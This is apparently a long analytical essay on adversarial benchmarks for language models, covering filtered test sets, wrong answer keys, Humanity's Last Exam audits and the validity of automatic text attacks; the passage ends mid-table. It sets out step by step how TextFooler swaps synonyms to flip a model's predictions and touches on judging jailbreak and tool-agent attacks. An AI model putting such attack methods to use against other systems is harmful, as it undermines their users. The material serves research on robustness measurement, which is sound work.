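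After seeing a hundred examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, ESIM could apparently ignore the phrase "and true is true". This is no evidence that it could ignore an irrelevant remark in a customer's email.

It seems unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from a hundred sentence pairs, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the numerical set. They found that three simple rules could get more than 80% of the items right. For example, about a third of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. On Adversarial SQuAD, they think the model took advantage of the distracting sentence always coming last, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently had.

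The spelling result supports the opposite conclusion. Training on a handful of examples did not improve ESIM much on misspelled text, even in a version that read words letter by letter. A later model that passes such a test has therefore probably learned something that those few examples could not teach ESIM. However, all of these models are small and old, and modern ones learn from far more varied text.

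Inoculation can also do harm. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied it to RoBERTa on questions about tables, using 100 to 300 examples. The model improved on difficult altered items but got worse on the original tests. Its overall error in use could therefore rise, because questions like those in the original tests may be much more common than the altered kind, whose share is unknown.

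### ChatGPT on older adversarial sets

ChatGPT's early results show that success on test sets built for earlier models is hard to interpret. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version on five AdvGLUE tasks and on the third and hardest round of Adversarial NLI. ChatGPT made fewer errors than the nine other models on all six tests, but most of those models did little better than guessing.

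The model still got many items wrong. Its error rates on the AdvGLUE tasks ranged from 18.0% for matching questions to 39.9% for film reviews, with 183 errors on 576 items overall, or 32%. On Adversarial NLI it was wrong 55.3% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 66.7% of the time. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they match the share of wrong answers (14 of 78 is 18.0%). With only 78 items, the true error rate for matching questions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 28%.

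AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI were both built to fool models other than ChatGPT. For AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran automatic attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models and kept the altered items that fooled all of them. People then checked the answers. The resulting set was very hard for other models of that generation. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The people who wrote items for Adversarial NLI were also trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. ChatGPT's success shows that it shared fewer of those models' weaknesses, but nobody had searched for ChatGPT's own weaknesses.

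ChatGPT may also have seen the test items during training. Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided datasets from before 2022 in another part of their study for this reason, but AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI are both older than that. The team used AdvGLUE's public development set because the answers to its test set are private. ChatGPT's error rate of 32% suggests that it had not memorised the answers, although having seen similar items could still have helped.

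The study also includes a small comparison with natural data. On the altered film reviews, ChatGPT was wrong 39.9% of the time and DeBERTa-L, a far smaller model, 66.9%. On 331 real product reviews from the online shop Flipkart, both had an F1 score of 60.6. ChatGPT's large lead on altered reviews disappeared on real ones, though one pair of models on one task can't settle whether adversarial scores predict performance in use. The paper calls such alterations "prevalent in everyday interactions" but later describes adversarial inputs as something that does not exist in nature, and it doesn't measure how common they are. It also concedes that its classification tests "have nothing to do with the robustness of ChatGPT for online chatting experience".

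Researchers soon found further errors with new attacks. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instruction that tells a model what to do and left the test items unchanged. ChatGPT's scores fell by 18% on average, and by 33% on mathematics. GPT-4's fell by only 8%, but Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT, because attacking it directly cost too much. An attack aimed at GPT-4 might have lowered its scores further. Here too, a newer model did better on alterations that researchers had chosen for an older one.

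Passing an adversarial test set means less as the set ages, because developers have had longer to train on it and because the newest models may fail in ways the set's makers never looked for. An old set can still be useful, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in mathematics and question answering, Meta's models still scored substantially lower on adversarial sets, including Adversarial SQuAD from 2017, than on ordinary ones.

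### What a pass can establish

Defenders of these tests can reply that a pass still shows that a model can do the task. People often infer from a set of failures that language models cannot do something at all, such as recognise that a detail is irrelevant. If a model does it reliably, that conclusion is false, however rare such details are in use. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) makes this argument about distractor clauses in arithmetic problems. Recent models lost almost no accuracy once it excluded the ambiguous clauses.

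The reply is sound if the model had not seen the items and could not have guessed the answers. If a model answers 300 new, independent items without a mistake, its error rate on items from the same source is probably below 1%, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well. Fifty versions of one template are not independent, and the estimate does not apply to items from other sources. To show that a model can ignore irrelevant details in general, researchers need to vary the wording, position and subject of those details, so that the model cannot pass by using a single trick, such as skipping the last sentence.

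*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* draws a conclusion about one ability. It takes its high scores as evidence that the models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, and explicitly does not extend this to advanced mathematics or formal reasoning.

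## The case that low scores on adversarial sets understate a model

BERT scored 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI because Nie and colleagues had filled that test set with BERT's own errors. Bowman argues that such a score gives no information about a model's ability. If a model makes any errors, people can collect them into a test set on which it will score zero, whether it normally gets one question in a thousand wrong or half of them.

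Models that resemble the target model also do badly. Let $f$ be the target and $g$ another model, and suppose that the test set $Q$ consists of the ordinary inputs that $f$ gets wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(g)=\frac{\Pr_P[f\text{ and }g\text{ are both wrong}]}{\mathrm{Err}_P(f)}.$$

Suppose that $f$ and two other models each get 5% of ordinary inputs wrong. On this set, $f$ scores 0%, a model that shares four fifths of $f$'s errors scores 20%, and a model that shares one fifth of them scores 80%. People who try to fool a model don't draw their items evenly from ordinary inputs, so real sets won't match the formula exactly.

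The same method could give a careful person a score of 0%. In many language tasks, the answer key records a majority opinion. For SNLI and MNLI, five people judged each validation item, and it stayed in the dataset if at least three chose the same label. Even a well-qualified annotator will sometimes side with the minority, and a test made only of those items would mark all of that annotator's answers wrong. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

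This argument applies to sets that consist of one model's failures. It doesn't apply to HANS. McCoy and colleagues built HANS from templates and did not select the items that BERT got wrong, so BERT could have scored 100%.

In a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmark test sets. One of his reasons is that a harder test isn't necessarily more representative. A set that the best models are certain to fail may still leave out much of the skill it is supposed to measure. Such sets looked like a solution because researchers had begun to distrust ordinary benchmarks, on which weak systems were getting high scores.

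### Underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems seem less capable than they are. One of his examples is a paper that cited results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that people had written the items to make models fail.

He also objects to old results that researchers present as current. One example is Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences, for which he collected these F1 scores:

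| Test | ReasoNet Ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

The shortfall from a perfect AddSent score halved in two years, from 61 points to 31. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems, including in an award-winning 2020 paper. XLNet-Base still lost 20 points on AddSent, however, and scored about 10 points below the human score of 79.5.

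Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone reading the literature at that time would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

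Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that finds a system useful has little reason to trust researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may also ignore their warnings about bias. Researchers who underestimate current systems may prepare too late for more capable ones. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test's makers set out to trick that model or a similar one. He also considers exaggerated claims of success a serious problem.

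### Filtering with 18 target models

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of target model affects the result. They mainly studied AFLite because a filter can run again and again with different targets, whereas people would have to write a new set for each one. Their version works as follows:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
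2. Split the training items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on the number lists from one part, and use it to predict the labels of the other part and of all the evaluation items.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove every evaluation item whose score reaches a set threshold, along with the most predictable training items.
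5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, until few training items qualify for removal or the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

If item $i$ receives $m$ predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_m$ and its label is $y_i$, its predictability score is

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_j=y_i].$$

Simple classifiers, which never train on the evaluation items, do the filtering, so the target model doesn't automatically score 0% on the items that remain. Bowman warns that its score can still fall by an arbitrary amount.

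Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets against each of 18 target models, which ranged from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. In most cases, the first round of filtering removed more than half of the evaluation items.

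Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. When the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, was the target, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items, where guessing would give about 33%. The same models took both tests, so the selection of items accounts for the drop. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

Filtering also changed how models ranked. On MNLI and SNLI, strong targets put nearly all scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept that some of this instability is to be expected from a harder test. But when the target and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, nearly every tested model fell several places from its rank on the full set and none rose, which chance doesn't explain. The exceptions were the weakest models,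 which had little or no room to fall.

The five annotators also disagreed more about the remaining items, especially when the target was stronger. They largely agreed on the items removed in the first round, whatever the target. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If three annotators chose one label and two chose another, ordinary scoring gives a model full credit for the majority label and none for the other. One alternative is to collect more judgments on such items and test whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

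In a 2022 version of the study, Phang and colleagues added TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. It also produced harder sets, especially with stronger targets. They advised researchers to "tread carefully" with all of these methods.

### Items that people write against a model

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in three rounds, with BERT-Large as the target in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, they trained the target on SNLI, MNLI and the data from earlier rounds, so writers had to find errors that this training had not removed. AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues published in 2020, uses the same approach for reading comprehension. It has separate sets of questions targeting BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and an older model, BiDAF.

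Phang and colleagues trained models only on ordinary data and then tested them on both collections. About half of the models did no better than chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, but the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. A score below chance can't measure how much RoBERTa-Large knows about the task, but it is what one would expect when writers have collected that model's mistakes.

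On AdversarialQA, scores generally fell as the target model got stronger, although almost every model had an F1 score above 20. Stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones on both collections, which is some evidence in favour of sets that people write. The evidence that these sets are unfair to their own targets is weaker than it is for AFLite, because Phang and colleagues tested only two of the targets.

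Writers can also unintentionally put a model at a disadvantage. In his talk, Bowman points out that common collection tools make it easy to decide debatable cases against the target model. A writer who gets credit for fooling the model has a reason to see its answer as wrong. Nie and colleagues had other people check the supposed errors, which removes many bad items but can't settle questions that reasonable people answer differently.

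### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key also become more common when test makers keep only the questions a model failed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 2% of them, or 20, have a wrong key. A model answers 95% of the 980 sound questions correctly and misses 49. It is also marked wrong on the other 20, assuming its answers never match the wrong keys. Of the 69 questions it is recorded as failing, 20, or 29%, have a wrong key.

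More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the keys is wrong and the model is right on a share $a$ of the sound questions, the share of bad keys among its failures is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}.$$

This share rises as models improve:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Recorded failures | Share with a wrong key | Score of a perfect model on a set made of these failures |
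|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 118 | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 69 | 29% | 71% |
| 99% | about 30 | about 67% | about 33% |

If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 98% on it. On a set made of the items that a 99% accurate model was marked wrong on, the perfect model would score about 33%, and its makers might conclude that it had serious problems. A small share of wrong labels that hardly mattered when models were weak can therefore make a test set misleading when it is filtered with a strong model.

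Checking the answers lowers the share of wrong keys. If reviewers remove 16 of the 20 items with wrong keys in the 95% case, and no sound items, then 4 of the remaining 53 items, or about 8%, have wrong keys.

A recent study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, found a similar concentration of wrong answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the answer the models shared was right in 61 of the 69 disputed cases. The 63 wrong keys make up 1.2% of the questions the models answered but 91% of the disputed ones. MMLU is not an adversarial set, but filtering it for questions that strong models get wrong would collect many of these bad keys.

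### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that leading models had scored above 90% on tests like MMLU, which left little room to measure further progress. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

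Every question was first screened with a group of models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the work, lists them as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed to answer it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts then helped improve the questions and chose which to include.

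GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished set and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe these low scores as "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The screening models didn't score exactly zero because their answers vary between runs. GPT-4o's 2.7% doesn't measure its knowledge of expert subjects, because contributors could not submit the short-answer questions that it got right during screening. But screening probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since Grok 2 was not one of the screening models and scored only 3.0%.

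#### What audits found

The answer keys were also a problem. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, because many questions were so specialised. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's makers had students from leading US universities work through two samples of 200 questions, making corrections between the two. They estimated the remaining expert disagreement rate at 15.4% for the whole public set.

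For a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, their estimate was about 18%, or 25% if a single expert's dissent counts. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. An expert can therefore dispute a correct answer, but a rate of 15% is still high for a test on which the first models scored below 10%.

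Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the written explanation, which isn't scored, so these counts don't show that most of the original answers were wrong. One question with a wrong answer asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same language model both drafts text and decides whether to accept each drafted word. The answer key put the rate below 1 because different hardware routines can give slightly different numbers, but in theory it is exactly 1. A model that answered 1 would have lost the point, and a screen like the one for Humanity's Last Exam would have counted the question as difficult.

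The corrections raised scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% overall and from 14% to 52% on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must have made up about a quarter of the set. That share is higher than the makers' estimate of 15.4% would suggest, though it includes questions whose wording needed repair.

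All seven models in the main results scored higher on the changed questions than on the corrected set as a whole, though the difference for Gemini 3 Pro was less than a point. One likely reason is that wrong keys had made some fairly easy questions look hard, so they passed the screen. Another possible reason is that the new keys are biased towards the models' answers, because Zhai and colleagues used models to check the old answers and suggest some of the repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' output.

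The faulty questions also made models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

Even so, wrong answer keys and faulty wording explain only a small part of the low scores. GPT-5.2 missed 67% of the original questions, and the corrections recovered about 10 of those 67 points.

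#### Later versions and scores

The makers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam itself. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In tests that Zhai and colleagues published in February 2026, the best score on the original questions was about 40%.

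These figures are not strictly comparable with those from early 2025. The newer models sometimes had tools, HLE-Diamond is a different selection of questions, and developers have had access to the public questions for almost two years. But no model could legitimately score 80% on a set whose questions were mostly faulty or unanswerable. The first scores made 2024's models look worse than scores on unscreened questions would have, but the test still measured knowledge and reasoning that those models largely lacked.

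### Replies to the argument

One reply is to change the target model as models improve. In Adversarial NLI, the second and third rounds used a stronger target than the first, so a developer could not succeed just by fixing BERT's errors. New rounds also keep a test from becoming too easy. However, each round still consists of its target model's failures. RoBERTa-Large scored below chance on the later rounds, which shows that the disadvantage had moved from one model to another. A new round also does not make the absolute score easier to interpret, because the score still depends on how selectively people collected the items.

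Researchers can also use several targets. Phang and colleagues think this could spread the disadvantage more evenly, and that weighting the results from different targets might make rankings more stable. Using several targets would take more resources, and they don't expect it to reduce the number of items on which annotators disagree, because they found the same pattern with every target.

Using several target models can even make wrong keys more common, if a question is kept only when every model fails it. Suppose the earlier test with 20 wrong keys used a second model that is also 95% accurate on sound questions. If the two models made their errors independently, both would miss only about 2.5 of the 980 sound questions. Both would still be marked wrong on the 20 questions with wrong keys, which would make up about 89% of the set. Real models share many errors, so the true figure would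 lie between 29% and 89%. Keeping questions on which the models disagree would avoid much of this problem, because good models are usually all marked wrong on a question with a wrong key.

The strongest defence of adversarial collection is that the data has other uses. Bowman himself calls it promising for training models, analysing their behaviour and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Phang and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues in which models did better after training on data from many successive rounds, though whether such training helps on natural data is a separate question. Even when the target model scores 0%, a developer can diagnose problems by reading the failures, noticing that many involve numbers or negation, and looking for the cause.

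Bowman proposes a slower way to design a benchmark, based on those findings. Researchers would choose the language skills and subjects to test, hire careful people to write a representative sample of items, and check the answers thoroughly. He thinks this has become more affordable, because pretrained models no longer need a large training set for each test, and the test itself can be small. He also suggests writing questions that defeat unqualified people instead of a model, as was done for QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Such questions can be difficult without being chosen because one particular model got them wrong.

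## Measurement errors in automatic text attacks

A filtered test set inherits wrong answers from its source, but a program that rewrites test items can add new ones. The program changes the text and keeps the old answer key, often without anyone reading the result. If the change alters the right answer, the test marks a correct response as wrong. The program can also miss some of the model's errors, which makes the model look better than it is.

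### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program that many later studies use. It needs only the target model's predictions and the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the model gives each label. It starts from a text that the model labels correctly:

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right label drops. It ranks the words by this drop and leaves out common ones such as "the".
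2. For the highest-ranked word, it finds up to 50 likely synonyms. It does this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a second model that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers.
4. It tries the remaining candidates on the target model. If any of them changes the prediction, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops.
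5. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

If $p_y(x)$ is the model's confidence in the right label $y$ for text $x$, the importance of a word $w$ in step 1 is

$$I(w)=p_y(x)-p_y(x\text{ without }w).$$

When deleting the word changes the prediction, the program also adds the rise in confidence for the new label.

On film review sentences, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words. The attack depends heavily on ranking words by their importance to the model's prediction. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

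Many of the changes preserve the meaning, such as turning "The child is at the beach" into "The youngster is at the shore", but others alter it. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the new version negative, but the switch counts as an error by BERT.

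Jin and colleagues acknowledge that changing a word can change the correct label. In one of their examples, the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, and the attack changes the second from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The second sentence no longer follows from the first, because the kid could be a boy. When they had people label 100 altered items from each of two datasets, the labels matched those of the originals for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs.

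### Stricter checks on meaning and grammar

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four constraints that an altered text may have to meet, and illustrates each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
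| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "Sha1l i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The constraints on an attack depend on its purpose. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document may not care if readers notice that it has been altered. An edit that preserves a sentence's meaning can also change the correct answer. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" could do this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

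Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an older program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Jin and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but they had asked whether the two texts were similar. People may call two sentences similar because most of the words match, even when the meanings differ.

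For half of TextFooler's outputs, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People could tell real film reviews from altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method and tightened its checks. They added a grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for a swapped word and 0.98 for the sentence. Their survey participants now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved meaning. The share of attacks on BERT that succeeded fell sharply:

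| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter checks | Stricter checks without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold made the most difference. Removing the grammar checker instead raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

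Loose checks also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model.

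These results don't show that most of TextFooler's original successes had the wrong label. A strict threshold also removes some valid changes, and a text can lose part of its meaning without changing from a good review to a bad one. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured loss of meaning and change of label separately. In the study, 378 people judged reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine attack programs.

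People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals. For two other programs, BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, not much better than guessing. The same participants rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. So TextFooler often damages a review's meaning but seldom changes its correct label. Label changes are likely to be more common in tasks like SNLI, where replacing "kid" with "girl" is enough to change the label.

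Better synonyms may be hard to find, even for people. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that the swapped words preserved meaning, regardless of which attack chose them. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people look for substitutions that would fool a model under constraints such as preserving meaning. The texts people wrote were no better than the programs' texts, but people needed only a handful of tries, while a program might need thousands.

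### When the checking model is at fault

TextFooler relies on one model to judge whether the meaning has changed while it attacks another. Let $f$ be the target model and $S(x,x')$ the similarity score that the checking model gives to the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$. The attack succeeds if

$$f(x')\neq f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad S(x,x')\ge\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity. Both conditions can hold because the target model made a mistake, or because the checking model gave a high score to two texts that mean different things.

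Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a text that fools the checking model a second-order adversarial example. In one case, the first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side. The attack changes the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the target model correctly switches from "follows" to "contradiction". The sentence encoder used as the checking model still scores the two versions of the second sentence as similar, so the attack would wrongly record an error by the target model.

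Morris attacked the checking models directly to see how easily they could be fooled. A program replaced at least three words in a sentence with their opposites and looked for results that still scored above the similarity threshold. At any threshold, ordinary attacks on the target models succeeded more than twice as often as these attacks on the checkers. The sentence encoder that TextFooler uses was harder to fool than BERTScore, another similarity measure, in all nine comparisons.

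Morris takes this as a sign that most examples in the literature may be real errors by the target model. The experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because it measures how often a deliberate search can fool the checker, not how often TextFooler's own outputs happen to. Measuring the latter requires people to read those outputs.

### What AdvGLUE's makers rejected

When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they had people read many attack outputs. Automatic filters first removed texts that did not fool all the target models or that changed too many words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, and a text stayed in only if at least four of them chose the original label.

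These steps removed an average of 86% to 96% of successful attacks, depending on the task. On sentiment analysis, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. The paper's breakdown does not support its abstract's claim that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed about 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, some only because they did not fool all three models. Of the examples people read, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

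People therefore rejected between 50% and 70% of the texts they saw, or roughly 10 to 28 of every 100 attack outputs. This rejection rate may not be typical of the outputs they didn't see. If a change alters the right answer, good models should all change their predictions, so requiring a text to fool three models may favour texts with the wrong label. The limit on changed words probably has the opposite effect.

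### A revised success rate

Gupta and colleagues tried to build these checks into the score itself. Let $C$ be the set of items that a model gets right, $y(x)$ the right label for $x$, and $x'$ the altered version. The usual attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{old}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y(x)].$$

This formula assumes that the right label is still $y(x)$ after the change. The revised rate adds two conditions:

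$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y(x),\ \ y(x')=y(x),\ \ D(x')=\text{real}\big].$$

The altered text must keep its correct label, and a detector $D$, trained to recognise altered text, must classify it as unaltered. GPT-4 judged whether the label had changed.

Gupta and colleagues ran five attack programs against 19 models on MNLI and on AGNews, a set of news articles that models sort by topic. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them, had the smallest drop on MNLI, at 51.5 percentage points. For three of the five programs, the correct label had changed in about 40% of the altered MNLI items, according to GPT-4. The share was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug. On AGNews, where swapping a few words seldom changes an article's topic, the share ranged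 from 11% to 32%.

GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and Gupta and colleagues put its error rate at 10% to 20%. Suppose that it makes errors at the same rate $e$ on changed and unchanged items and picks either of the two wrong labels equally often. If a share $t$ of the labels has really changed, GPT-4 will report a share

$$r=t\left(1-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)+(1-t)\,e.$$

With $r=0.40$, the true share is still large, at about 35% if GPT-4 is wrong 10% of the time and 29% if it is wrong 20% of the time. A human check of 100 of TextFooler's MNLI items also supports this. One of the researchers judged 35% of them invalid because they made no sense or could reasonably take either of two labels. GPT-4 agreed with that researcher on 80% of the remaining items.

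The fall to 6% is harder to interpret. If 40% of the altered labels had changed for GPT2-XL as well, removing those items would leave a success rate of at least 55%, and the detector would account for at least 49 of the 89 points of the drop. Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's own outputs, which gave it an unusual advantage against this attack. It was less effective against the other programs and missed most of BAE's altered texts. The 6% comes from at most 100 items, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

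The detector also changes the score so that it measures the model and filter together. This is useful to a company that runs such a filter to stop attackers, but it is a poor measure of how the model itself handles unusual wording. If a customer writes a sentence that resembles TextFooler's output, the filter will block it, and the formula will count that as a success for the defence. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI items.

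Researchers still use language models as judges, with mixed results. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model judged whether a reworded prompt kept its meaning. Two people checked 150 examples, and their agreement with the model was 0.68 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but a substantial number of items could still be invalid.

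Judging whether an attack has worked can be even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on attempts to get harmful answers from models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. The scoring method also affects the measured success rate. In *COPEX* (2026), which tests AI agents that use outside tools, average attack success was 76.7% when fixed rules checked the record of the agent's actions and 83.3% when a language model judged the outcome.

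### When the search stalls

All the errors so far make a model look more fragile than it is. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found one that makes a fragile model look robust. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's confidence drops. If the model is almost 100% confident whatever the text, every drop is close to zero and the ranking is mostly noise.

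A classifier usually computes its confidence from raw scores $l_1,\dots,l_k$, one for each of the $k$ possible labels:

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(l_i/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the confidence in the top label towards 1 but doesn't change the order of the labels, so the model's predictions stay the same.

Suppose a model's raw score for "positive" is 3 points higher than its score for "negative", and deleting one word cuts the lead to 1 point. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 95% to 73%, so the word is clearly important. At a temperature of 0.05, confidence is above 99.9999% both times. A program that stores numbers at ordinary precision could round both values to 1, which would make the word appear not to matter.

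Raina and colleagues made this change to DeBERTa and tested it on short movie reviews. They also tested DDi-AT, a training method meant to make models robust, which had the side effect of making them extremely confident. The figures are the percentage of reviews each version labelled correctly.

| Version of DeBERTa | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.11 |
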